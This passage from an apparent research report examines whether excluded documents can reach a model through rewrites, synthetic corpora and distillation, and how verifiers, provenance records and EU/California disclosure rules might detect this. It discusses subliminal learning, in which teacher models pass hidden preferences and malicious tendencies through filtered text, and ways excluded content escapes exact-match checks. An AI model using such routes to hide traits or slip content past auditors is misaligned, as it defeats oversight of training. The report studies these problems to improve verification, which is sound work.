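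The stage of training may also matter. Chang and colleagues found that later checkpoints gained no more from an exposure than earlier ones. In *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) reused the fictional passages while training OLMo checkpoints further on biomedical abstracts. They found that later checkpoints learned new facts less well and forgot more.

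### Stored facts that questions cannot reach

A model can give a high probability to the right ending of a sentence and still fail to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed that this gap can be large. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving the date and city of birth, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, then trained them further on questions and answers about half of the people. They then tested whether the models could answer the same questions about the other half, having read those people's biographies but no questions about them.

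| Biographies of each person in the training data | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts always in the same order | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| One wording, in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, always in the same order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in a different order | 96.6% |

The models trained on one biography of each person learned the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of a fact correctly more than 99% of the time. Yet they could answer hardly any questions except those about birth dates, which always came straight after the name in the biographies. Making the model larger didn't help, and neither did training on each biography 1,350 times.

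To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read facts off the model's internal activity at different points in a biography. In models trained on one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the text stated it. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the preceding facts, such as the birthday and degree, which are missing from a question that gives only the name. In models trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the classifier identified all six facts almost perfectly as soon as the name appeared.

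This experiment compares more and less varied versions of the same content, with no original text to rewrite, so it shows the value of variety but doesn't measure what rewriting loses. The contrast is also sharper than it would be in a real model. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions about half of the people into the first stage of training, the models answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half correctly, even with one biography each. Varied biographies of some people also made it easier to retrieve facts about people with only one biography. Real training data contain many questions and many subjects described in several ways, so a commercial model might well be able to answer questions about a document it was trained on in only one wording.

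### Expanding a small library

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, used real documents instead of invented biographies. They wanted to teach Meta's Llama 3 8B the content of 265 articles and short books (1.3 million tokens), and tested it with 4,609 multiple-choice questions without showing it the documents during the test. Their method, EntiGraph, has a language model list the people, places and ideas in a document, then write many texts about how two or three of them are related. For a report on the Arven bridge, one text might discuss the bridge and the river Sel, and another the bridge, its engineer and the railway.

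GPT-4 produced 455 million tokens in this way, about 350 for every token in the originals. Training on them raised Llama's accuracy from 39.49% to 56.22%. Llama without this training scored 60.35% when it could search the originals while answering, so training on the synthetic text alone gave 80% of the improvement that searching the originals did. Each doubling of the synthetic text raised accuracy by a similar amount.

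Training on the originals lowered Llama's score below 39.49%, even though the researchers had tuned the number of passes and mixed in ordinary text. They suggest that repeating a narrow collection many times damaged the model's general command of English, and that a single version of each fact was too little to learn from. Plain paraphrases did better than the originals but much worse than EntiGraph. The researchers stopped at 38 million tokens of paraphrases because each addition helped less.

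It may seem odd that rewriting can teach more than the source, since it adds no information. Yang, Band and colleagues explain this with a simple mathematical model in which a document is a set of stated relations between pairs of things. Suppose the report says on one page that the Arven bridge carries the northern railway, and on another that the northern railway supplies a quarry. A model trained on the report may learn both statements but not the link between the bridge and the quarry, which a synthetic text about the two would spell out. After t synthetic texts, the share of all possible relations that the model knows is roughly

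A(t) = p + C × (1 − Σ μₖ(1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

where p is the share stated in the document, and C reflects how many more can be reached through a chain of stated relations. Some relations turn up in the synthetic texts sooner than others: aₖ is the chance that the next text supplies a relation of type k, and μₖ is the proportion of relations of that type. As t grows, the sum shrinks to zero and A approaches p + C. Relations that nobody could deduce from the document stay out of reach. A curve of this shape fitted the measured accuracy closely.

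The quarry example is difficult for a verifier because the synthetic text states something that follows from the excluded report but does not appear in it. A judge that looks for the same statement in both texts would find no match.

Varying the topics of rewrites seems to matter as well as varying their wording. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) also found diminishing returns from rewriting documents in different styles, and suggests that the rewrites kept covering the same topics. When the researchers focused each rewrite on a particular question about the document, accuracy rose faster as they added text, and the advantage was clearest above 100 synthetic tokens per original token.

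### Explanations without the original

EntiGraph used far more text than the originals contained, so quantity could explain part of its success. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, kept the quantity of text equal. They collected 36 computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports that appeared too late to be in OLMo 2's training data. They then used a language model to turn each document into "auxiliary views", which are blog posts, textbook chapters and questions with answers that explain the same content to different readers.

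The experiment closest to real pretraining resumed the training of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and added text about the documents in each of 100 steps. Every version used the same number of tokens about the documents. The factual questions asked for short phrases from the originals, and the inference questions required the model to draw a conclusion. The last column gives the average log-probability of the original phrases as endings to reworded sentences, with numbers closer to zero meaning higher probability.

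| Text added | Factual questions | Inference questions | Log-probability of the original's phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% | −16.30 |
| Original only | 37.2% | 42.1% | −10.00 |
| Original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% | −10.33 |
| Original, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3% | 49.2% | −9.56 |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | 50.9% | −11.99 |

The model that never saw the originals answered the most questions correctly, even though the factual questions came from sentences in the originals. It was also less likely than the other trained models to produce the originals' exact phrases. Its scores rose modestly, by 8 points on factual questions and 9.6 on inference questions, but training on copies of the originals raised scores by only 2.9 and 0.8 points. The factual result is more reliable because it is based on 4,515 questions, compared with 322 for the inference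 result.

The auxiliary views contained fewer of the answers than the originals or the paraphrases did, so repeating the answers more often does not explain why they taught more. Lee and colleagues found that the originals contained 70% of the answer phrases to the factual questions, at least one of 49 paraphrases contained 60%, and the auxiliary views contained only 33%. They also tried eleven settings of different language models as writers, and all of them produced views that taught more than paraphrases did. The writer with the least knowledge of the subjects gave the best results.

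Paraphrases hardly helped here, which seems to contradict the biography experiments. Lee and colleagues attribute the disagreement to batch size. In small batches, their larger models began to overfit after about 20 exposures to the same original, and paraphrases delayed this until about 40. Large batches contain more unrelated text, which also prevents overfitting, so paraphrases added little. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 sequences, and Chang and colleagues used 2,048.

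That is probably only part of the explanation. When Chang and colleagues reduced their batches to 128, the model still accumulated knowledge much as before. But they stopped after ten exposures, fewer than it took for Lee's models to start overfitting. Allen-Zhu and Li trained theirs for hundreds of passes. The tests also differed. Only Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model to answer questions and then checked whether it could retrieve facts it had stored earlier.

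### What a check of the wording would find

In Lee's experiment, the model trained only on auxiliary views learned the most as measured by the multiple-choice questions, but it gave the original's phrases the lowest probability of the four trained models. A verifier who tested only those probabilities would therefore rate it the least exposed. Training had still made the phrases far more probable, but the verifier could detect this only by comparing the model with an unexposed copy.

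Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) came even closer to an auditor's situation in *FictionalQA*. They had GPT-4o invent events and describe each one in several documents, including news articles, social media posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. They then trained Llama and Gemma models on most of the documents about each event and held back the rest. Each held-back document resembles an excluded text whose rewrites remain in the training data.

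The models could almost never complete the last 50 tokens of a held-back document word for word, however long they were trained. But training on the other documents raised their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the events, especially in larger models. A check for verbatim memorization, which is the retention of a text's particular wording, would therefore have correctly indicated that these models had not been trained on the held-back documents, no matter how much of the content they had learned.

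The researchers also trained models on bare lists of the facts about each event. The models memorized the lists quickly but improved least on the questions. A model can thus memorize a text without being able to use its content, or use the content without having memorized the text.

The gain in accuracy is hard to interpret because models trained on two thirds of the events also improved on questions about the remaining third, almost as much as on the events in their training data. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that they cannot separate knowledge of the facts from familiarity with the style of the invented material, and they suspect that the events overlap more than they intended. The same problem affects loss. The models improved nearly as much at predicting documents about unseen events as at predicting held-back documents about familiar ones. A lower loss on an excluded text therefore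 does not prove that a model was trained on rewrites of it.

Varied rewrites can therefore teach content as well as or better than copies of the original, while leaving less evidence of its wording in the model. However, they add more text to the training data. At EntiGraph's rate of expansion, a 10,000-token report would become about 3.5 million tokens of synthetic text. If the developer declares this text, a verifier has hundreds of chances to find a passage that resembles the report. If the developer doesn't declare it, the extra training still changes the weights more than one document would, but 3.5 million tokens is well below the roughly 25 million that Choi and colleagues detected by retraining. Seven reports expanded at the same rate would reach that size.

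### Long documents and practical knowledge

Most of these results concern short facts, and the models are small by current standards. The biography models had at most 682 million parameters, and Chang's had at most 7 billion. Varied rewrites seem to have more effect on larger models. In Lee's experiments, auxiliary views gave the 1-billion-parameter model little advantage over copies and paraphrases, but the benefit grew with model size up to 32 billion parameters, the largest size tested. Nobody has published the same comparison for models as large as those leading companies now sell.

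The best evidence on long, practical documents comes from medicine. Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on rewrites of all 178 official Brazilian clinical guidelines, but never on the guidelines themselves. The guidelines specify who should receive a treatment, the dose and the monitoring, and half are longer than 117,000 characters. Four language models generated the rewrites, which comprised about 70 million tokens of paraphrases, encyclopedia-style articles, and questions with answers. The questions and answers covered only half of the guidelines, and the figures below are for the other half.

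| Training text | Open questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 27.9% |
| Paraphrases | 73.0% |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 76.9% |
| Paraphrases and articles | 83.8% |
| Paraphrases, articles, and questions about other guidelines | 86.3% |

The untrained model scored 86.7% when it could search the guidelines, so training on rewrites helped almost as much as searching the documents. Paraphrases alone were much more useful here than in Lee's experiment, though no model was trained on the original guidelines for comparison. When one writer produced the full mixture instead of four, the model trained on it scored 66.3%. Abonizio and colleagues credit the variety of writers for the difference, but four writers also produced four times as many documents, so some of it may come from quantity. When the Qwen model wrote its own training texts, the score was only 50.1%. Those texts were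 less than half as long and left out many doses and monitoring intervals, so detail clearly mattered too.

The model was less reliable on exact details. In a second test, it judged whether statements were true or false, and each false statement had one detail changed, such as a dose. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Training on the full set of rewrites raised the model's accuracy from 59.4% to 71.1%, and reinforcement learning on similar statements about the other guidelines raised it to 83.9%.

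These scores show that a model can learn the contents of long practical documents from rewrites alone. None of the experiments tested whether a model trained on either rewrites or originals can guide someone through a procedure. Each question covers one piece of information, but a procedure may fail if one step is wrong. If a model got each of 20 steps right 86.3% of the time, independently, it would get all 20 right only about 5% of the time. Real errors are not independent, and a user with some training could correct many of them, so the true figure could be much higher.

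## Training corpora rewritten by language models, and the records kept of them

Abonizio and colleagues rewrote medical guidelines for an experiment. Many developers now rewrite much of their ordinary training text because it improves their models, so a verifier can't take a rewrite as a sign that someone wanted to evade a rule.

### How rephrasing became routine

In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested an early version of the method. They had Mistral-7B, a small open model, paraphrase passages from C4, a public web corpus, for instance in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. They limited passages to 300 tokens because the model tended to lose information from longer ones. Models of up to 1.3 billion parameters learned about three times as fast from a mixture of originals and rewrites as from C4 alone.

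A year later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI described the same practice in *Kimi K2* (2025), its report on a trillion-parameter model. The company's pipeline rewrites factual texts in varied styles and from varied perspectives. It rewrites long documents in pieces, keeping the context, and joins the results. It then compares the meaning of each rewrite with that of its source. The team also turned mathematical documents into study notes and translated others into English.

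The team tested whether rewriting text works better than repeating it by training an early checkpoint in three ways and scoring each version on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Training text | Passes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rewrite | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten rewrites | 1 | 28.94% |

Most of the improvement came from replacing the original with a single rewrite, and varying the rewrites added only 1.6 points. The team gives no margin of error, so the 1.6-point gain could be due to chance. The team rewrote each of its other large collections of factual text at most twice.

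The practice has grown since. About 10 trillion of the 22 trillion tokens in the main corpus of *K2-Horizon* are synthetic. They include 566 billion tokens of study guides and 1.5 trillion tokens of dialogues, which OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS rewrote from mathematical solutions by Alibaba's Qwen3. GPT-OSS wrote another 3.18 trillion tokens from retrieved web documents, in forms ranging from legal memoranda to lesson plans.

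Smaller projects also rephrase their training text. *From Data to Device* (2026), a report on a German model for phones, calls rephrasing "standard practice". The model's developers turned 84 billion tokens of web text into 73 billion tokens of textbook and blog prose. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) systematically compares instructions, generating models and source texts, and its researchers used the best combination to produce a dataset of 486 billion tokens.

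A developer can also inherit rewrites that others made. About 70% of the training corpus in *Motif 3* (2026) comes from Nemotron, Nvidia's family of public datasets. Most of the Nemotron web text that the K2 Team used consists of rewrites, so some of the Nemotron data in Motif's corpus probably does too. A verifier therefore learns much less from knowing that a corpus contains rewrites than from knowing which documents were rewritten.

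### Recasting unsafe text instead of deleting it

Some developers rewrite text for safety. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite unsafe text in a safer context. They used twelve sets of instructions, for formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures, and produced over 100 billion tokens. The model had to explain why the material was sensitive and make each sentence safe to read by itself. The researchers wanted to keep "essential factual information" that deletion would lose.

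One of the paper's examples shows how much a rewrite can still lose. The original is a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. It mentions three Black victims and explains that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewrite, a child asks about the picture and a parent talks about lynching and racism. The excerpt printed in the paper keeps the subject and the postcard but drops the town, the year, the number of victims and the postcards' popularity as souvenirs.

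For the most harmful texts, those scored 4 or 5, the researchers generated conversations in which a user makes a harmful request and an assistant refuses and explains why. These refusals can teach a model that a subject is dangerous while passing on little of the original text.

The share of attacks that got harmful output from the 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. That result reflects the whole method, including filtering and warning labels, so it does not isolate the effect of rewriting. It also measures the model's output, which can be a refusal even when the model has learned the information.

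Whether such a rewrite complies with an exclusion rule depends on the rule's purpose. If the rule is meant to keep racist propaganda out of training, a history lesson about the propaganda complies. If the rule excludes the Arven report because the owner wants to keep the bridge's load limit secret, a lesson explaining that engineers should never publish the limit of 40 tonnes does not comply, because it reveals the limit. A rule excluding hazardous science resembles the second case, because a method still works when it comes with warnings. The rule would have to specify which information must not survive rewriting, and the developer would have to check the rewrites for it.

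### How excluded content gets in by accident

If a developer rewrites its documents before using an exact-match check to remove those on the exclusion list, the check will delete the Arven report but leave its rewrites. Checking the sources before rewriting would prevent this. String matching on the finished text is a poor substitute, since the methods Spiesberger and colleagues tested removed few reworded test questions.

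Deleting the report from the training files is also not enough if the generating model can still retrieve it elsewhere. An excluded document left in a search index like the K2 Team's could be among the eight documents that the model receives as source material. When the team scanned its data for test questions, the collection built mainly from retrieved documents had the second-highest match rate, 0.017%. The questions could have come from the retrieved documents or from the generating model's memory.

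Filters can send excluded text to be rewritten. In *From Data to Device*, the developers rephrased documents that they had judged to be of low educational quality, and in *Safety Pretraining*, the researchers rewrote text because it was unsafe. If a pipeline rewrites everything that a filter rejects, an excluded report can return in new words. Excluded text can also arrive in inherited data. Nvidia had no reason to apply Motif's exclusion list when it rewrote the web text that Motif later used, and Motif's developers could apply the list to the original sources only if Nvidia's datasets identified them.

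The model that rewrites a text may also add its own knowledge. *Rephrasing the Web* checked for this by comparing the vectors of originals and rewrites for the first 1,000 samples from each dataset. The pairs were more similar than two halves of the same text, and the paper concluded that the rewrites added no information. But an added or corrected date barely changes a vector, so the comparison can't rule out small additions.

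One of their results may reflect such additions. A model trained only on rewrites scored 44.0% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, against 34.1% for a model trained on a similar amount of original text. The researchers suggest that Mistral corrected misconceptions as it rewrote. But the question format probably accounts for much of the gain, because in their smaller experiments, training on Mistral's question-and-answer rewrites gave a score of 43.0%, while training on its Wikipedia-style rewrites gave only 36.3%.

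The risk is greater when the generating model has no source text to follow. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from the South Korean company SKT, describes one pipeline that starts from existing texts and another that generates knowledge from topics. In the second, the model presumably must supply most of the facts. If it had trained on the Arven report, it could write an article about the bridge for a developer that never had the report. A generating model can also pass on traits that no reader would notice in the text.

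### What a provenance record needs

A provenance record could reveal many of these routes. For a passage that a model rewrote from the Arven report, the record would need the following entries.

| Entry | Example | What a verifier can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| All sources | Hashes of the report and of the passage that the model received | Compare them with the exclusion list |
| Earlier rewrites | Records for any source that a model wrote | Trace the text back to its first source |
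| Generating model | Hash of the exact weights | Run the same model |
| Instructions and settings | Full prompt, random seed and software version | Repeat the generation |
| Later editing | Removal of a closing sentence | Reproduce the final wording |
| Output | Hash of the text used in training | Find it in the declared data |

These entries make an exact-match check useful again, because the source entry contains the Arven report's hash, which the verifier can look up. The source needs two hashes because pipelines often divide documents before rewriting them. The developer and the verifier still have to hash the same version of the report.

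For the study guides in *K2-Horizon*, GPT-OSS rewrote solutions that Qwen3 had written for problems from an existing collection. A record that listed only the last step would omit where the problems came from. For texts based on retrieved documents, the record must list up to eight sources each. It must also include later editing. GPT-OSS ended 73% of its programming tasks by wishing the reader good luck, and the team deleted those words, so a hash of the unedited output would not match the training text.

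Records of how each text was generated would take little storage. The K2 Team generated 1.1 billion texts from retrieved documents. Storing 32-byte hashes of eight sources, the model, the prompt and the output for each text would take about 390 gigabytes, compared with 8.4 terabytes for the published collection that includes these texts. The team's search software already links each retrieved passage to its document, so the pipeline would only have to save the link.

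### Regenerating a sample

A verifier can test the records by choosing some at random, fetching their sources and rerunning the listed model on them. An exact match would be strong evidence that the record is true. But small rounding differences between processors can change a single word, and the text after it may then differ too.

A more tolerant test checks the recorded text one token at a time. At each position, the verifier gives the model the source, the instructions and the text so far, and checks whether the model would have chosen the next recorded token. If the record is accurate, mismatches should be only occasional. If the listed source does not include the year the bridge opened, the model would be unlikely to choose "1931" unless it had learned the date in training.

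Models that reason before they write complicate this test. The K2 Team ran GPT-OSS at high reasoning effort to write texts from retrieved documents, and kept only the final texts. Each final text depends on the reasoning before it, so a verifier could not check the tokens properly without that reasoning. The developer would have to store the reasoning too, or the verifier would have to regenerate all of it and accept that the result may differ. A developer that used a commercial model over the internet might be unable to offer either test once the provider withdrew the model.

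Simple paraphrases take modest computing time. *Rephrasing the Web* reported in 2024 that Mistral-7B generated about 3 million tokens an hour on one Nvidia A100 processor. At that speed, regenerating a million passages of 300 tokens takes about 100 processor-hours. Larger models that produce long reasoning would need far more.

As with retraining, random checks expose widespread errors but easily miss rare ones. If only 20 records in a billion are false, a sample of a million has only a 2% chance of including one. Searching the listed sources for the excluded report covers every record and takes little work, but it depends on those records being true. Regeneration can therefore provide evidence that the records are generally reliable, but it cannot establish that one particular report stayed out of the corpus.

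A record can also pass the regeneration test without showing where a text originally came from. The test confirms only the listed step, so it will succeed even if the listed source is itself an unmarked rewrite of the Arven report. A record of which model generated the text also does not show what that model was trained on. If the developer has entered a rewrite as an ordinary web page, there is no generation step to repeat. In such cases the verifier may test the finished model, but *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* (2026) warns that tests using the original wording can fail when a model has trained on an undisclosed transformation of it.

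To confirm that the records describe the data the developer used, the verifier also has to match the output hashes against the kind of training transcript Choi and colleagues proposed.

### What disclosure rules require

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. A provider must state whether it created synthetic data for training or had someone else create it. If so, it must give the type of data, name the generating models that are on the market and describe any others in general terms. The template does not require the instructions given to those models, hashes of their outputs or a list of source documents.

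Other parts of the template could provide clues. Providers must name large public datasets and list the internet domains from which they collected the most content. A reader might learn that a provider had collected text from the site that hosts the Arven report, but not whether the provider had collected or rewritten the report itself. Rewrites inherited from another company would presumably appear under the name of the public dataset, outside the section on synthetic data.

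California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. They must state whether they used synthetic data generation in development, and may explain why. They must also disclose whether they cleaned, processed or modified the datasets, and why. The law does not require them to name the model that generated the synthetic data or to link its outputs to their sources.

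A developer that had rewritten the Arven report could therefore complete both disclosures truthfully without mentioning the report. European regulators can obtain more information than the public, because the AI Act also requires technical documentation of where training data came from and how they were curated, and the Commission's AI Office can request it. That documentation would identify the source of a particular rewrite only if the developer had recorded the source when the text was generated.

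## Models trained on the output of other models

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the output of another, the teacher. A developer that trains on text that a language model has rewritten is doing a form of distillation. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, as Anthropic notes in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

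*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of distillation. In sequence distillation, the student model trains on text that the teacher model wrote, as it would on any other text. In logit-based distillation, it trains on the probabilities that the teacher gives to possible next tokens. These probabilities reveal far more of what the teacher has learned than the text does. After "The Arven bridge opened in", a text has only one continuation, but the teacher's probabilities might be 70% for 1931, 5% for 1913 and tiny values for thousands of other tokens.

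Suppose the teacher trained on the excluded report about the Arven bridge and the student did not. If the teacher then writes an article that gives the bridge's opening date, the article is a rewrite like any other. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that a teacher may also recite passages it has memorized, which exposes its students to its own training data. A search of the student's data for the report's content could find both the article and the recited passages. But if the student could also learn about the bridge from the teacher's text on other subjects, the search would miss that text.

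### Preferences learned from numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues showed that some traits pass from one model to another through unrelated text. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They discarded every answer that contained anything besides numbers and separators, then trained a student model on the rest, without the instruction about owls. When asked to name their favourite animal, these students chose owls more often than the baseline. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) gives the difference as 48 percentage points. Teachers that had learned to give malicious answers also passed on that tendency, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

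The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. Nief, Fu and colleagues report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that it appeared for only four animals in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. A Qwen student model did not pick up the preference for owls from a GPT-4.1 teacher.

Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under suitable conditions, imitating a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in the teacher's direction. The simplest case takes only a few lines. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its preference, and let J(x) be the matrix that describes how the output on a text x responds to small changes in the weights. On that text, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about J(x)Δ. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJ(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ, where η is the step size. The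 overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

Δ · ηJ(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ = η‖J(x)Δ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap is never negative, whatever the text is about, so the student never moves away from the teacher. But if the teacher's change has almost no effect on its output for x, then J(x)Δ is close to zero and the student hardly moves. If the student and teacher start from different weights, J(x)Δ no longer describes the difference between their outputs, and the argument fails.

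Later experiments found some transfer between different models, though much less. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used small open models, most with 160 million parameters. The models' publishers had varied the random initial weights and the order of the training data separately. The table shows the share of students that were more likely than every control student to choose the teacher's animal, and the median rise in that probability among only those students.

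| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar contrast in larger models. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, a Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers. A Llama student trained on the same sequences named them in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

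Part of the signal can be how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn at random, keeping only those frequencies. These lists still produced 40–92% of the original effect in the Pythia models, but only 5–36% in four larger OLMo models. The preference had evidently changed which numbers the teacher used most often.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In one setting, a student of a teacher that favored wolves named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same standard introductory instruction as in training, but in only 12.9% without it. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find it after training all the weights of a Pythia model, so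 it is not purely a product of LoRA, but nobody can yet predict reliably when it will occur.

### Faithful paraphrases from a biased teacher

Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary paraphrases, which are a more typical kind of training text than number lists. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student. They told the teacher to love an animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. A language model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less or contained words related to the animal. They trained each student on 10,000 paraphrases and compared it with one trained on paraphrases from a teacher with no favourite animal.

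The preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points and the preference for eagles by 11.1. Elephants and wolves gained only 2.6 and 2.1 points, and the 3.6-point gain for owls could be due to chance. The researchers then had the teacher that preferred dolphins paraphrase insults about them. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points, although it had trained on text that described dolphins as vicious or ugly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) replicated the basic result with a preference for tigers in Llama 3.1 8B.

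A verifier's judge can therefore be right that a paraphrase has the same meaning as its source and still miss something the student will learn from it. In Gisler's experiment, a second language model rejected only about 2% of the paraphrases of unrelated sentences that the first had accepted, and the researchers found no systematic drift in meaning when they inspected some by hand. They did not have people rate the paraphrases for faithfulness, though, so small differences in meaning may remain. However, a preference for dolphins requires no new information, because GPT-4.1 nano had already learned what a dolphin was, whereas the opening date of the Arven bridge would be new to the student.

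### A fresh student of a suppressed model

Unlearning is further training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. It often only hides the knowledge, and a little training on related material brings it back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such hidden knowledge passes to a student.

The researchers trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean, and treated Korean as the knowledge to remove. In a parallel experiment, they tried to remove multiplication and division from a model while keeping addition and subtraction. They suppressed the unwanted ability with one of three unlearning methods, then trained a student model with random starting weights to match the suppressed model's probabilities. Finally, they trained all the models on the removed material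 for 500 steps at several learning rates and recorded the fastest recovery.

The suppressed models relearned the ability quickly, but their students took much longer, in some cases almost as long as a model whose training data had never contained the material. The result depended on how well the unlearning had worked. In arithmetic, the best method left the teacher with 80% accuracy on the problems it was meant to keep and 1.3% on those it was meant to unlearn. A weaker method left it with 62% and 6.8%, and its student relearned the ability more easily.

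In another comparison, Lee, Foote and colleagues used a teacher model that had never trained on Korean. They trained two students to match it, one starting from random weights and the other from the weights of the model that knew Korean. Both students ended up with almost the same outputs as the teacher, but the one that started from the Korean model's weights relearned Korean much faster. Questioning the students alone would not have revealed this difference, so a verifier who suspects hidden knowledge needs the weights to retrain the model and measure how fast the knowledge returns.

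Training a student from random weights is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the suppressed model and using distillation to repair it:

θ = (1 − α)θₛ + αβN

Here θₛ stands for the suppressed model's weights, N for random noise and β for the scale of the noise, while α sets how far the weights move from the originals towards noise. A larger α removes the knowledge more thoroughly but makes the repair take more compute. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as retraining on perfectly filtered data did. It used 60–80% of the compute and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. In a 2-billion-parameter model, it also slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88 points, and other methods had a similar trade-off on that model.

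The distillation used unlabelled pretraining text, which could include the unwanted material. The student learned to match the suppressed teacher's predictions on that text rather than to predict the text itself. An exact-match check of this dataset could therefore find excluded documents even though the student had learned little from them, which is the reverse of the usual problem with rewrites.

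These results are compatible with Cloud's. The teacher that preferred owls shared its starting weights with the student, and its preference still affected the numbers it generated. The students in the unlearning experiment started from random weights, and unlearning had already changed the outputs that would have taught them Korean. The experiments also differ in what the student had to learn, since a preference, unlike a language, uses concepts the student already has, so it is unclear how much of the contrast comes from the starting weights. Researchers could test this by giving the student the teacher's own initial weights, from before it learned Korean, and then distilling the suppressed teacher into it.

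### Facts that the text does not state

Subliminal learning can pass on more than preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) taught a Qwen teacher model an arbitrary function that turns four whole numbers into four others. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn the function well. It then extended 250,000 lists of words and answered 10,000 ordinary requests, and the researchers removed everything that contained digits or words from the task.

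The teacher had an R² of 0.92, meaning that its answers explained 92% of the variation in the correct answers. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities scored 0.38, compared with 0.27 for the best straight-line formula, so it had learned some of the function's finer structure. A student trained only on the teacher's text scored 0.00. It always replied in the right format, with four whole numbers, but had learned nothing useful about which numbers were correct.

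Training on text alone improved a skill that the student already had. A student trained on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated requests went from 27.3% to 59.8% accuracy at counting letters. Nvidia's Nemotron did not improve when it was trained on the Qwen teacher's answers.

Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, came closest to testing individual facts. They had a GPT-2 model, the teacher, memorize 6,000 random sequences of three numbers, each paired with one of 1,000 arbitrary labels. They then trained a student model of the same design on the teacher's probabilities for some of the sequences. The labels followed no pattern, so a student without the teacher's help would get about 0.1% of the remaining labels right.

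| Share of the sequences in the student's training data | Correct labels on the rest |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 65.2% |

A student trained on 80% of the sequences could correctly label about 780 of the 1,200 left out of its dataset. A linear model is a simple example of how this can happen. A linear teacher with 1,000 weights can memorize yes-or-no labels for almost 2,000 random inputs. Each raw output the student receives from the teacher gives it an equation in those weights, so after about 1,000 outputs it can solve for all of them. The student can then compute the teacher's answer for any input, including those it never saw. In an experiment with 1,600 weights, the student recovered at least 99% of the missing labels once it had seen slightly more than 1,600 outputs.

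This result depends on conditions that a set of documents would rarely meet. The missing items had exactly the same form as the training items, and the student received a probability for every possible label, smoothed so that small differences counted. In the smaller networks tested, deleting the lowest probabilities made the student worse at the missing items.

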